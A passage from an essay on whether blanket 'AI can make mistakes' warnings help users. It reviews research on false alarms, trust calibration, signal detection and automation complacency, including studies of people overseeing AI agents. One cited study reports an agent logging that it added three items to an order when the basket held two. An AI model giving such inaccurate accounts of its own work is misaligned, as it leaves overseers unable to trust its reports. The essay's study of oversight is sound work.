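Manzey and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence against this prediction. When people could check whether an alarm was real, they kept responding even though most alarms were false, presumably because checking let them avoid both ignoring a real problem and acting on an imaginary one. Most chatbot users can check answers too. But even the least accurate alarm in those experiments was right 10% of the time, while a warning attached to every answer from an AI with a 2% error rate would be right only 2% of the time. The alarms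 also came separately and each called for a decision, whereas a chatbot's footer is always there and requires no response.

If users come to see the warning as a false alarm, they will probably still believe that AI makes mistakes. They are more likely to stop believing that checking its answers is worth their time, and when stakes and error rates are low, they would often be right. The danger is that users who learn to skip checking restaurant opening hours might also skip checking the dose of a medicine, because the same warning appears beside both.

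Users who have stopped believing a blanket warning might also discount the specific warnings that replace it. In one of LeClerc's earlier experiments, students who began with inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. This is only a conjecture for AI warnings, and it may be too pessimistic, since users would notice if warnings suddenly became rare.

### Why people still heed weather warnings

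A warning can keep its influence despite a high false alarm ratio. In Lim and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents agreed that a false alarm made them more likely to listen to future tornado warnings and follow directions, while 38% agreed that it made them second-guess those warnings. Respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. People may flatter themselves in surveys, but collision warnings in cars provide firmer evidence. Few of these warnings precede a near-collision, yet studies of police-reported crashes have found that the warnings reduce crash rates, as Song and Wolfe (2026) note in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*.

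Several features of weather warnings could explain why they remain somewhat effective after false alarms, though these studies did not test the explanations against one another. The most obvious is that the stakes are high and easy to see. A tornado can kill, sheltering usually takes only minutes, and a dark sky or a siren makes the danger feel real. By contrast, a wrong AI answer looks much like a right one, and most questions to a chatbot involve no danger. Medical and legal questions are exceptions, but a blanket warning does not distinguish them from other questions.

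Tornado warnings are also rare. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys averaged about 13 in five years, and a chatbot user can see that many AI warnings in a morning. A rare false alarm is a minor inconvenience, but checking every answer takes time throughout the day, so people have a much stronger reason to ignore AI warnings.

People also tend to trust whoever issues a weather warning. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, people who trusted their local weather providers more thought false alarms were less common, whatever the actual ratio. AI warnings come from the company that sells the product. A company's admission that its product is faulty should be more believable than a boast, but not if users take it for a legal formality. Warnings from a teacher or a doctor might be more convincing, as long as that person seemed to know how reliable current models are.

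People can often understand why a weather warning was a false alarm, for example because the storm weakened or passed a few miles to the north. LeClerc cites research on driver warning systems which found that people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. A false alarm from a chatbot's footer has no comparable explanation, because nothing about the particular answer prompted the warning. A note that the model had found two conflicting sources would make sense to a reader even if the answer turned out to be right.

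The gap between false alarm ratios of 75% and 98% is also larger than it looks. At 75%, one warning in four comes true. At 98%, one in 50 does, so a person who follows the advice must make more than 12 times as many checks to find each error. Studies of tornado warnings show that people can tolerate many false alarms when the danger is grave, but they give little reason to expect the same patience with a warning below an AI's answer about train times.

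## Calibrated trust compared with general distrust

A blanket warning can make people's decisions worse even if they notice it and believe it. General distrust leads people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones, and they lose more right answers as models improve. Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with a system's reliability on the task at hand, avoids much of this loss, but a warning that never changes can do little to produce it.

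### Calibration, resolution and specificity

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on machines such as autopilots and factory controllers, and gives an influential account of appropriate trust. People can trust such machines too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them, losing the benefits.

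Lee and See judge trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. Resolution is how finely their trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts a chatbot that is right 70% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution, and their level of trust can suit at most one of the two.

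Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function or moment. A traveller with high functional specificity might trust a chatbot to translate a menu but not to remember a ferry timetable. A traveller with high temporal specificity would trust the timetable more when the chatbot had just looked it up online.

A blanket warning has no specificity, because its wording is the same for every task and the same before and after a search. This is a serious gap because models' reliability varies so much across tasks. The warning can't improve resolution either, since "AI can make mistakes" is equally true of a model that is wrong once in five answers and one that is wrong once in five hundred. It can only change the general level of trust, and lowering that level helps people who trust AI too much but harms everyone else. If the warning made a user suitably cautious about the chatbots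 of 2023, that user might now be too cautious, unless good experiences have since raised their trust.

Distrustful people don't seem to be better at catching automation's failures. Lee and See describe an experiment with automation of constant reliability, in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say that this needs more research. A warning may not affect people the way a distrustful temperament does, but the result is a reason to doubt that less trusting people are always more careful.

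### A stricter threshold and better discrimination

People can reject more wrong answers by raising their acceptance threshold, which means requiring an answer to be more convincing before they accept it, but they will then reject more right answers too. If they instead improve their discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, they can reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

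Suppose a user accepts 95% of an AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A warning lowers both figures by 10 points, to 85% and 70%. The gap is still 15 points, so the user has become stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A decision is correct if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. When 90 of 100 answers are right, the user makes 85.5 + 2 = 87.5 correct decisions without the warning and 76.5 + 3 = 79.5 with it, because the warning leads them to reject nine more right answers and only one more wrong one.

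The last column below shows a user with better discrimination, who still accepts 95% of right answers but only 40% of wrong ones.

| Right answers out of 100 | Correct decisions, no warning | Correct decisions, with warning | Correct decisions, better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 91.5 |
| 50 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| 30 | 42.5 | 46.5 | 70.5 |

The warning helps when most answers are wrong, makes no difference when half are wrong, and does harm when most are right. Being better at telling right answers from wrong ones helps in every row, though it adds only 4 correct decisions when 90 answers are right.

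These totals treat the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't. Let r be the share of answers that are right, A the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and R the loss from rejecting a right one. If a warning lowers both acceptance rates by the same amount, s, it prevents an average loss of s × (1 − r) × A per answer and causes an average loss of s × r × R. It is worthwhile only if

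A / R > r / (1 − r).

The right-hand side is the odds that an answer is right, which are 9 at 90% reliability and 99 at 99%. The size of the shift, s, cancels out, so where a strong warning does harm, a milder one also does harm, though less.

If rejecting a right answer wastes 5 minutes and accepting a wrong one wastes an hour, accepting the wrong answer is 12 times as bad. The warning is then worth having for a model that is right 90% of the time but not for one that is right 99% of the time. For the dose of a medicine, accepting a wrong answer could be thousands of times as bad as rejecting a right one, and the warning would be worth having for both models.

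Real warnings may not reduce acceptance of right and wrong answers equally. If a warning lowers acceptance of right answers by a points and of wrong ones by b points, it helps only when the ratio of the loss from accepting a wrong answer to the loss from rejecting a right one exceeds (a / b) × r / (1 − r), where r is the model's reliability. At a reliability of 99%, with both mistakes equally harmful, the warning would have to reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than 99 times as much as acceptance of right ones.

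### General warnings about false news

Some experiments have found that AI disclaimers made people warier of good and bad advice alike, but there are few such experiments. Researchers have been testing general warnings about false news for longer.

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 2,994 American adults, recruited online in May 2017. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else rated the accuracy of nine political headlines, six of them false, on a scale from 1 to 4. Some people first read a general warning about misleading articles, with advice on spotting them, modelled on one that Facebook had used. Independently of the warning, some people saw tags under four of the six false headlines, stating that two fact-checking sites had either disputed them or rated them false.

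| Intervention | Change in belief in false headlines | Change in belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags | −0.24 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| "Rated false" tags | −0.34 | +0.03 (not significant) |

For the tags, the middle column covers only the headlines that carried them. The general warning slightly reduced belief in both false and true headlines, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Belief in true headlines fell more, but that difference could be due to chance, so the warning's effect looks much like the equal shift in the worked example. The tags reduced belief in false headlines more than the general warning did, and had no measurable effect on belief in true ones.

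The general warning also didn't make the tags work better. But when people saw both the warning and "Rated false" tags, their belief in true headlines did not fall (the estimates imply a change of +0.05). Perhaps people directed their suspicion at the tagged headlines. Clayton and colleagues tested several such combinations, though, so this result may be a fluke.

They suggest that their warning may have had a "tainted truth" effect, which psychologists first described in eyewitnesses. People who learn that an account of an event may contain misinformation tend to overcorrect and recognise fewer of the things that really happened. In one set of experiments, this affected people's memory of peripheral details but not of central ones. In *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Monitoring*, Higham and colleagues (2017) found that warnings about particular questions were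 especially effective against misinformation, and sometimes improved memory of what really happened.

The same trade-off appears when people judge whether someone is lying. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience to fake news* (2022) describes experiments in which researchers made people suspicious of a message's sender. These people became better at detecting false messages and worse at recognising true ones.

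*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test with 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Most participants saw an imitation Facebook page with two posts containing fact-checks, tips on judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. Each of these three types had two versions. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

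In the United States, five of the six interventions reduced belief in false claims by 0.14 to 0.37 points, and four reduced belief in true claims by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, four interventions also reduced belief in true claims, but only the fact-checks clearly reduced belief in false ones. No effect in Hong Kong was statistically significant. Only the fact-checks in the United States significantly improved discernment, which Hoes and colleagues measured as the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones.

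Hoes and colleagues argue that extra scepticism may do more harm than good, because most people see far more reliable news than misinformation. Results from the United States support this argument. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation there lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 points and in true claims by 0.125 points. If a one-point drop in belief matters equally for true and false claims, that coverage does more good than harm only where at least 47% of claims are false.

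The results count less against general warnings than the paper's title suggests. The intervention most like a general warning, a set of tips for spotting "fake news", did not significantly reduce belief in true claims in any country. In the United States, all the effects, useful and harmful, had disappeared a week later. A permanent footer could renew its effect every day, but people also get used to it.

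Results from other studies are mixed. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* (2024) reports that tips on judging news made American adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. It also cites earlier research in which such tips improved people's judgement of political news for several weeks. Freeman (2020), in *Warnings can alert consumers to ‘fake’ news*, describes a University of Georgia study in which people read four science articles, two of them fictional. A reminder that misinformation can pass for real news helped readers identify the false ones. But extra suspicion does much less harm when half the articles are false than it would with a chatbot that is nearly always right.

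News readers may also be more sceptical than chatbot users to begin with. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from 67 research articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People recognised false news more reliably than true news, by about a third of a standard deviation. A general warning makes such readers even more sceptical. Many chatbot users seem to accept most of what they read, so making them more sceptical might do less harm.

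### Can people learn to discriminate?

Some researchers reply that the right training makes people better at telling reliable information from unreliable information without making them suspicious of everything. Most of this debate is about inoculation against misleading messages. To settle it, researchers have to separate this ability, called discrimination, from the threshold at which people start to distrust what they read, and the obvious measure doesn't do that.

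That measure is the gap between how often people accept true items and how often they accept false ones. Philip Higham, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, and colleagues have shown that a change of threshold alone can alter such gaps, so that researchers wrongly conclude that discernment has improved. They recommend signal detection theory, a set of methods for measuring the two separately. One of its measures of discrimination is

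d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the user who accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, d′ is 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80. If the user became stricter with no change in d′, and accepted only 85% of right answers, they would accept about 59% of wrong ones. The gap would grow from 15 points to 26 with no improvement in discrimination.

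By this measure, the equal 10-point drops in the worked example mean that the user's discrimination got worse. A warning that changed only the user's threshold would do less harm, because a user who accepts nearly everything first rejects the least convincing answers, which are more often wrong. For this user, at a reliability of 90%, such a warning would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did at least about 4.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, instead of 9 times. At 99%, it would still have to do about 48 times as much harm.

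Researchers who have applied signal detection theory to inoculation disagree about the results. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Inoculation games and videos made participants better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall.

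*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* draws on 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more inclined to call any item false, without making them better at telling true items from false ones. People did get better at this after three to four weeks, but by then they were also stricter about what they accepted as true. Paying people for correct judgements improved their accuracy in telling true from false without changing how readily they called items false, so part of the problem may be a lack of effort rather than ability.

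Part of the dispute concerns Bad News, an online game in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by using them. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) describes how Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed five experiments on inoculation, including one whose original report had left out people's ratings of three true tweets. They found that the game had made players more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. New data in *Mixed News* showed a similar pattern. Studies often leave out true items. Of 42 studies in the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 31 reported how credible people found misinformation, but only 12 reported how well people distinguished it from real information.

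Even if Simchon and colleagues are right, their result only weakly supports blanket AI warnings. The games and videos teach people to recognise manipulation, such as an appeal to fear. A one-line warning doesn't teach people to recognise errors, and when an AI gives the wrong date for a museum's free entry day, nothing in the wording reveals the mistake.

### Wrong labels on true headlines

Specific labels that are wrong can also reduce belief in true claims. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks that they knew came from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The fact-checks labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and two as unsure. They labeled only three of the 20 true headlines as true, four as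 false and 13 as unsure.

When people had to read these fact-checks, belief in the four true headlines that the AI had called false fell by 12.75 percentage points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points, perhaps because people took its uncertainty as a sign that the story might be true. Overall, the AI's fact-checks did not significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones.

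Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, and 15.6 of those points came from greater belief in the true ones. Similarly, people who doubt a reliable chatbot may gain more from evidence that an answer is right than from another reminder that it could be wrong.

The results for mislabelled and uncertain headlines come from an exploratory analysis of very few headlines. DeVerna called the model "now outdated" in an interview published as *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines* (Dolan, 2025). A current model should mislabel fewer true stories, but if people trust its labels more, each wrong label could do more damage.

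### How trust changes with experience

Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that depends on history. People first judge a system by its reputation, gossip and their experience of similar systems, but these matter less as they get to know it. In one field study they cite, workers' trust in new technology rested first on trial and error, then on understanding how it worked, and finally on faith. A blanket warning is part of a chatbot's reputation, so its influence should fade as people gain their own experience with the chatbot.

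A simple model shows how fast that could happen. Suppose a new user gives the warning as much weight as having seen ten answers, five of them wrong, so they expect the chatbot to be right half the time. After 20 right answers in a row, a rational estimate of its reliability is 25 out of 30, or 83%. After 90, it is 95%. At ten questions a day, the warning would have little effect on the user's estimate after nine days. If they had given the warning the weight of 100 answers, half of them wrong, their estimate after 90 right answers would be only 74%.

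In this model, a wrong answer counts for more as trust grows. When the estimate is r, it takes r / (1 − r) right answers to offset a wrong one, or 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Someone who believed the chatbot was almost infallible can therefore reasonably lose trust sharply after a single error.

Real people may update faster or slower than this. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which trust and use did not change to match changes in an aid's accuracy. But people who notice an obvious error may decide they can do better themselves and stop using the aid, according to *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021). *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019), a paper on automated driving, described research on how people come to trust machines appropriately as still "rather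 scarce".

Trust is more stable when it rests on several kinds of evidence. Lee and See distinguish a system's performance, its process (how it works), and its purpose (why its designers made it). Someone who trusts a chatbot only because it has given a run of good answers has no way to interpret the first bad one. If they knew that the chatbot struggles with recent events, they could attribute a wrong football score to that weakness and still trust it to convert recipes.

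No experiment seems to have followed people through a long run of right answers from an AI they were told to distrust. If people see that the answers are right, they will probably trust the AI more, and they may lose some trust in whoever warned them.

People who obey the warning may never find out that it is out of date. Someone who avoids a chatbot, or rejects its answers without learning whether they were right, gets no evidence that it has improved. People who trust a chatbot too much are more likely to correct their mistake, because they keep seeing its answers and eventually notice some errors. Even people who see an improvement may stay distrustful, as LeClerc's students did after a run of inaccurate forecasts.

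Knowing how often an AI makes errors does not necessarily reduce people's trust in it. Knocton and colleagues had 70 people look for mines in sonar images with a computer aid that was right 83% of the time. The aid gave false alarms on 12% of the images without mines in one part of the experiment and 24% in another, where it missed fewer mines. The half of the participants who knew the false alarm rate trusted the aid more than the others did. Their threshold for reporting a mine also stayed steady, while the others reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms.

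However, knowing the error rate did not help participants tell the aid's correct answers from its wrong ones. An overall error rate, like a blanket warning, doesn't show which answers are wrong. Participants also received no feedback on their decisions while using the aid, so they couldn't learn from the results.

### The cost of rejecting better answers

When an AI is more accurate than its user, rejecting its answers at random makes the final result worse. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the user alone is right 70% of the time. A user who accepts 1,000 answers gets 950 right. If a warning makes the user redo 200 of those, chosen at random, they get 140 of the 200 right instead of 190, which adds 50 errors and takes extra time. The extra errors equal the number of rejected answers times the difference in accuracy, so they increase as the AI improves.

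Even without a warning, the user in the worked example rejected too many answers. When 90 of 100 answers were right, the user made 87.5 correct decisions. Accepting every answer would have produced 90, because the user rejected 4.5 right answers and only 2 wrong ones.

Experiments with other kinds of automation suggest that people often lose accuracy in this way. Patton and colleagues report that a person working with an automated aid typically performs between the level of the person alone and that of the aid alone, so when the aid is better than the person, the pair usually does worse than the aid alone.

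In an experiment by Patton and colleagues, 126 people steered a ship on a screen and tried to work out which of six others was hunting or shadowing it. In earlier studies, unaided people had been right about half the time. An accurate but imperfect aid highlighted the most likely ship. People who used it were quicker and more often right, but they still did not do as well as the aid would have allowed. Explaining each recommendation made little difference. The researchers suggest that some people are generally reluctant to trust machines and so use them less than they should.

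People lose little, however, by ignoring an aid that is no more accurate than they are. After some practice, participants in Knocton and colleagues' experiment were right 84% of the time without the aid, about the same as the aid itself, and 81% to 82% of the time with it. People can't tell from a general warning whether they are in this position or that of Patton and colleagues' participants.

The harm from distrust also depends on what people do after rejecting an answer. Someone who doubts a chatbot's advice about two medicines will probably end up with a better answer if they ring a pharmacist, even if the chatbot was right, but a worse one if they guess.

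## Why people miss errors more often as errors become rarer

People who heed a blanket warning and check an AI's answers can still miss mistakes, and they tend to miss a larger share of them as mistakes become rarer. Psychologists have studied three causes: people's attention fades when they monitor something for a long time (vigilance decline), they miss a target more often when it seldom appears (the prevalence effect), and they monitor a machine less closely after it has worked well most of the time (automation complacency).

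All three reduce the benefit of checking. As a model becomes more reliable, checking can therefore become less valuable, both because there are fewer errors to find and because people find a smaller share of them.

### Attention during a long watch

Vigilance is the ability to sustain attention over a long period. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) points out that people also miss more signals in such tasks when signals are infrequent.

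*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* emphasises that the signals in vigilance experiments last only a moment, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the person examining it moves on. A wrong date in a chatbot's reply also stays on the screen. Vigilance decline is therefore a bigger problem for someone who spends an afternoon watching an AI agent click through websites than for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day.

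Attention doesn't always fade quickly. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), 141 students spent 15 minutes watching a stream of letters for an X that followed an A. Their average accuracy changed by only about two percentage points between the first and last quarters of the test. Students whose accuracy held up better were also better at finding rare targets in a separate task, but the correlation was modest (0.29).

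### The prevalence effect

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, and colleagues showed that people miss rare targets more often even when they can search for as long as they like. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

WBUR (2011) reported an example that Wolfe drew from laboratory experiments with luggage X-rays. A typical person searching 40 bags, 20 of which contained weapons, missed about four of the 20. When the same 20 bags were part of a pile of 1,000, the person missed eight or nine.

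In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. According to Peltier and Becker's summary, these included having people search in pairs, making them respond more slowly and mixing in other targets that appeared more often. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also caused more false alarms.

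Experts miss rare targets too. Over nine months, Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later reviewed all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. In the laboratory, they knew they were in a study, which may explain part of the difference.

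Extremely rare targets may be even harder to spot. Players of the game Airport Scanner spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been the least familiar, which could explain some of the gap. People could likewise miss particular kinds of AI error that are very rare. A chatbot might be wrong 2% of the time overall but confuse milligrams with micrograms only once in 5,000 answers, so even a user who expected some errors would have little reason to expect that one.

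### How rarity changes the acceptance threshold

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not change significantly. For someone checking an AI's answers, the equivalent is accepting less convincing answers when errors are rare.

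Lowering the threshold is often sensible. Let p be the error rate, A the loss from accepting a wrong answer and R the loss from rejecting a right one. A person does best by rejecting an answer only if what they have noticed about it is at least

(R / A) × (1 − p) / p

times as likely with a wrong answer as with a right one. If the two losses are equal, this figure is 1 when half the answers are wrong and 49 when 2% are.

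Suppose someone with a d′ of 2 checks 1,000 answers, 20 of which are wrong. If they use the threshold that would be best at an error rate of 50%, they miss about 3 errors but reject about 156 right answers. If they use the threshold that is best at 2%, they miss about 17 errors and reject only about 2 right answers. The second threshold produces about 18 mistakes in total, compared with about 159 for the first. But if accepting a wrong answer does 49 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the first threshold is better.

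The effect may be weaker in everyday life than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after each decision whether they had been right, which chatbot users seldom do. In studies of driving hazards and of matching unfamiliar faces, the effect appeared only with such feedback. Without feedback, people who classify ambiguous items sometimes do the opposite and count more items as targets when real targets become rarer.

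Smaller studies in the meta-analysis also reported larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Most experiments used rates between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. All of them tested visual search, and looking for a false sentence in a report may work differently.

### An experiment on labelling rare cells

People's expectations can matter even when the real frequency of targets stays the same. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where members of the public label medical images. Participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous. They received feedback after each judgement on a third of the pictures. Of the remaining pictures, for which they received no feedback, 20% showed blasts.

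The researchers varied how many of the feedback pictures showed blasts, and whether participants gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability. When 20% of the feedback pictures showed blasts, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in the pictures without feedback and gave false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. When 50% did, participants missed fewer blasts but gave more false alarms. The change may have been partly deliberate, because participants competed for prizes on the feedback pictures alone, so those who saw many blasts there had good reason to report them more readily.

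Asking several people to check doesn't necessarily help. Epping and colleagues also re-analysed an experiment in which students learned beforehand what share of the cells would be blasts. When the share was 10%, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more. A majority vote does worse than an individual once each person misses more than half of the targets. For example, if three people each independently miss 60% of errors, a majority vote will miss 65%. Acting on any single objection would catch 78% of the errors, but it would also let through every reviewer's false alarms.

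Those students received feedback only in practice rounds, so knowing that blasts were rare may have been enough to make them miss more of them. Replacing "AI can make mistakes" with an accurate figure, such as "1% of answers are wrong", could therefore make people less likely to recognise an error when they see one.

People's doubts can still contain useful information. When participants on DiagnosUs gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, the researchers could correct for their habit of underestimating the chance of a blast. Nine people's judgements, pooled and corrected this way, missed about 9% of blasts, compared with 28% for nine pooled yes-or-no answers. The correction relied on pictures with known answers, which an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have.

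### Automation complacency

The prevalence effect can occur whether a person or a machine produced the material, but automation complacency comes from working with a machine that has usually been right. In a widely cited review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

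Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of seeking or weighing other information. A blanket warning is a very short instruction, so it is unlikely to prevent the bias where fuller instructions have failed. It might still reduce the bias, and the research Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed predates chatbots.

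Parasuraman and Riley say that how well people monitor a machine depends on their workload and on the machine's reliability and consistency. Too little work may be a problem as well as too much. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that people's capacity for attention shrinks when automation lightens their workload. Someone using an AI agent could face both problems. At first they could have nothing to do while it works, and later the other jobs they take on to fill the time could compete for their attention.

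More capable automation can also make failures harder to handle. In the 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the experience they need when something goes wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* recounts later research which found that higher levels of automation can leave people less able to understand what a system is doing and to step in. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said that AI had sped up their work but left their coding skills "getting rusty".

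Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning dispute how far this finding applies outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report that licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator did not show the expected trade-off between better routine performance and worse handling of failures. Christopher Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the finding. Even if Jamieson and Skraaning are right about trained operators, people who use AI for work they never learned to do themselves may be less able to handle its failures.

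### People overseeing AI agents

The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* shows that people can check an AI agent's work and still miss its errors. Each of the 36 participants completed six programming tasks, and in two of them the agent's code had a hidden defect that the compulsory automatic tests did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. In at least 37 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, the participant had done more than run the compulsory tests, so few of the misses came from a failure to check.

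Many of these extra checks could not have revealed the problem. In about a third of the tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would still have given the correct total, while a test with a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

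A recent failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the automatic tests. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

The second figure comes from six people, and one more success would have doubled it. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, but the difference between the two figures remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure. The researchers call the evidence suggestive. If the pattern holds up, an agent that visibly fails once in 50 tasks will seldom prompt its users to check more carefully when they need to.

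*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes similar failures in everyday tasks. In the first of its three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company oversaw an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts still ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order, although the basket contained only two.

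People who accepted wrong answers in these studies often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. With the new interface tested in the third study, they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Each study had only 12 participants, so the size of this effect is uncertain. But in both papers, people were confident about work they had failed to check properly, so they had no obvious reason to look again.

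### Errors that are harder to spot

The errors that remain in a better model may be harder to detect as well as rarer. Blatant failures are the easiest to notice, so developers may fix those first. People would then miss a larger share of the remaining errors, even if they were just as attentive and needed no more evidence than before to flag an error.

Suppose people catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, and an older model makes mostly obvious errors. Its successor makes almost no obvious errors but nearly as many subtle ones.

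| Model | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 80 | 20 | 24 | 24% |
| Newer | 4 | 16 | 13 | 66% |

This is a problem for people who check an answer only if it looks wrong. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 99 of the 890 people who gave a valid answer about checking (11%) said they checked when AI output looked suspicious or absurd or contradicted what they knew. The question was open-ended, so others may do the same without mentioning it. This habit works well for obvious errors, such as a recommendation for a restaurant in the wrong country, but not for plausible ones, such as last year's opening hours for the right restaurant. Kelley and colleagues warn that it could lead people to skip checking when the only errors are difficult to detect. They add that people's inclination to check may change as mistakes become fewer or subtler.

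### What a general warning can do

A general warning can prompt people to check when they otherwise wouldn't, which helps if they would recognise the error once they looked. It might also counteract the prevalence effect by making people expect more errors. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment in which people who correctly reported no target were falsely told, 20% of the time, that they had missed one. People then found more targets but also gave more false alarms. To have a similar effect, a warning about a reliable chatbot might have to exaggerate its error rate, and users' experience would soon contradict it.

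A blanket warning cannot keep a reviewer alert through a long afternoon, and it doesn't identify specific cases a programmer should test, such as refunds. Employers can pay people to stay alert, though this becomes much more expensive as errors become rare. They can also have people practise on failures introduced on purpose.

Missing a larger share of errors doesn't necessarily cause more harm. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong and people miss 20% of those errors, or 40. If a better model gets only 20 wrong and people miss 45% of them, they miss 9. Once the error rate falls below 4%, people would miss fewer than 40 errors per 1,000 answers even if they checked nothing.

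The comparison assumes that the errors are equally serious and that people use both models for the same work. If each missed error does more than about 4.4 times as much harm with the better model as with the old one, total harm rises even though people miss fewer errors. That could happen if people start trusting the better model with decisions about medicines or contracts that they would not have left to the old one.

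## The case for keeping a general warning

The best arguments for keeping blanket warnings hold even if most people don't act on them. A notice that helps one reader in a thousand may be worthwhile if it is almost no burden to the other 999.

### Newcomers and the cost of a short notice

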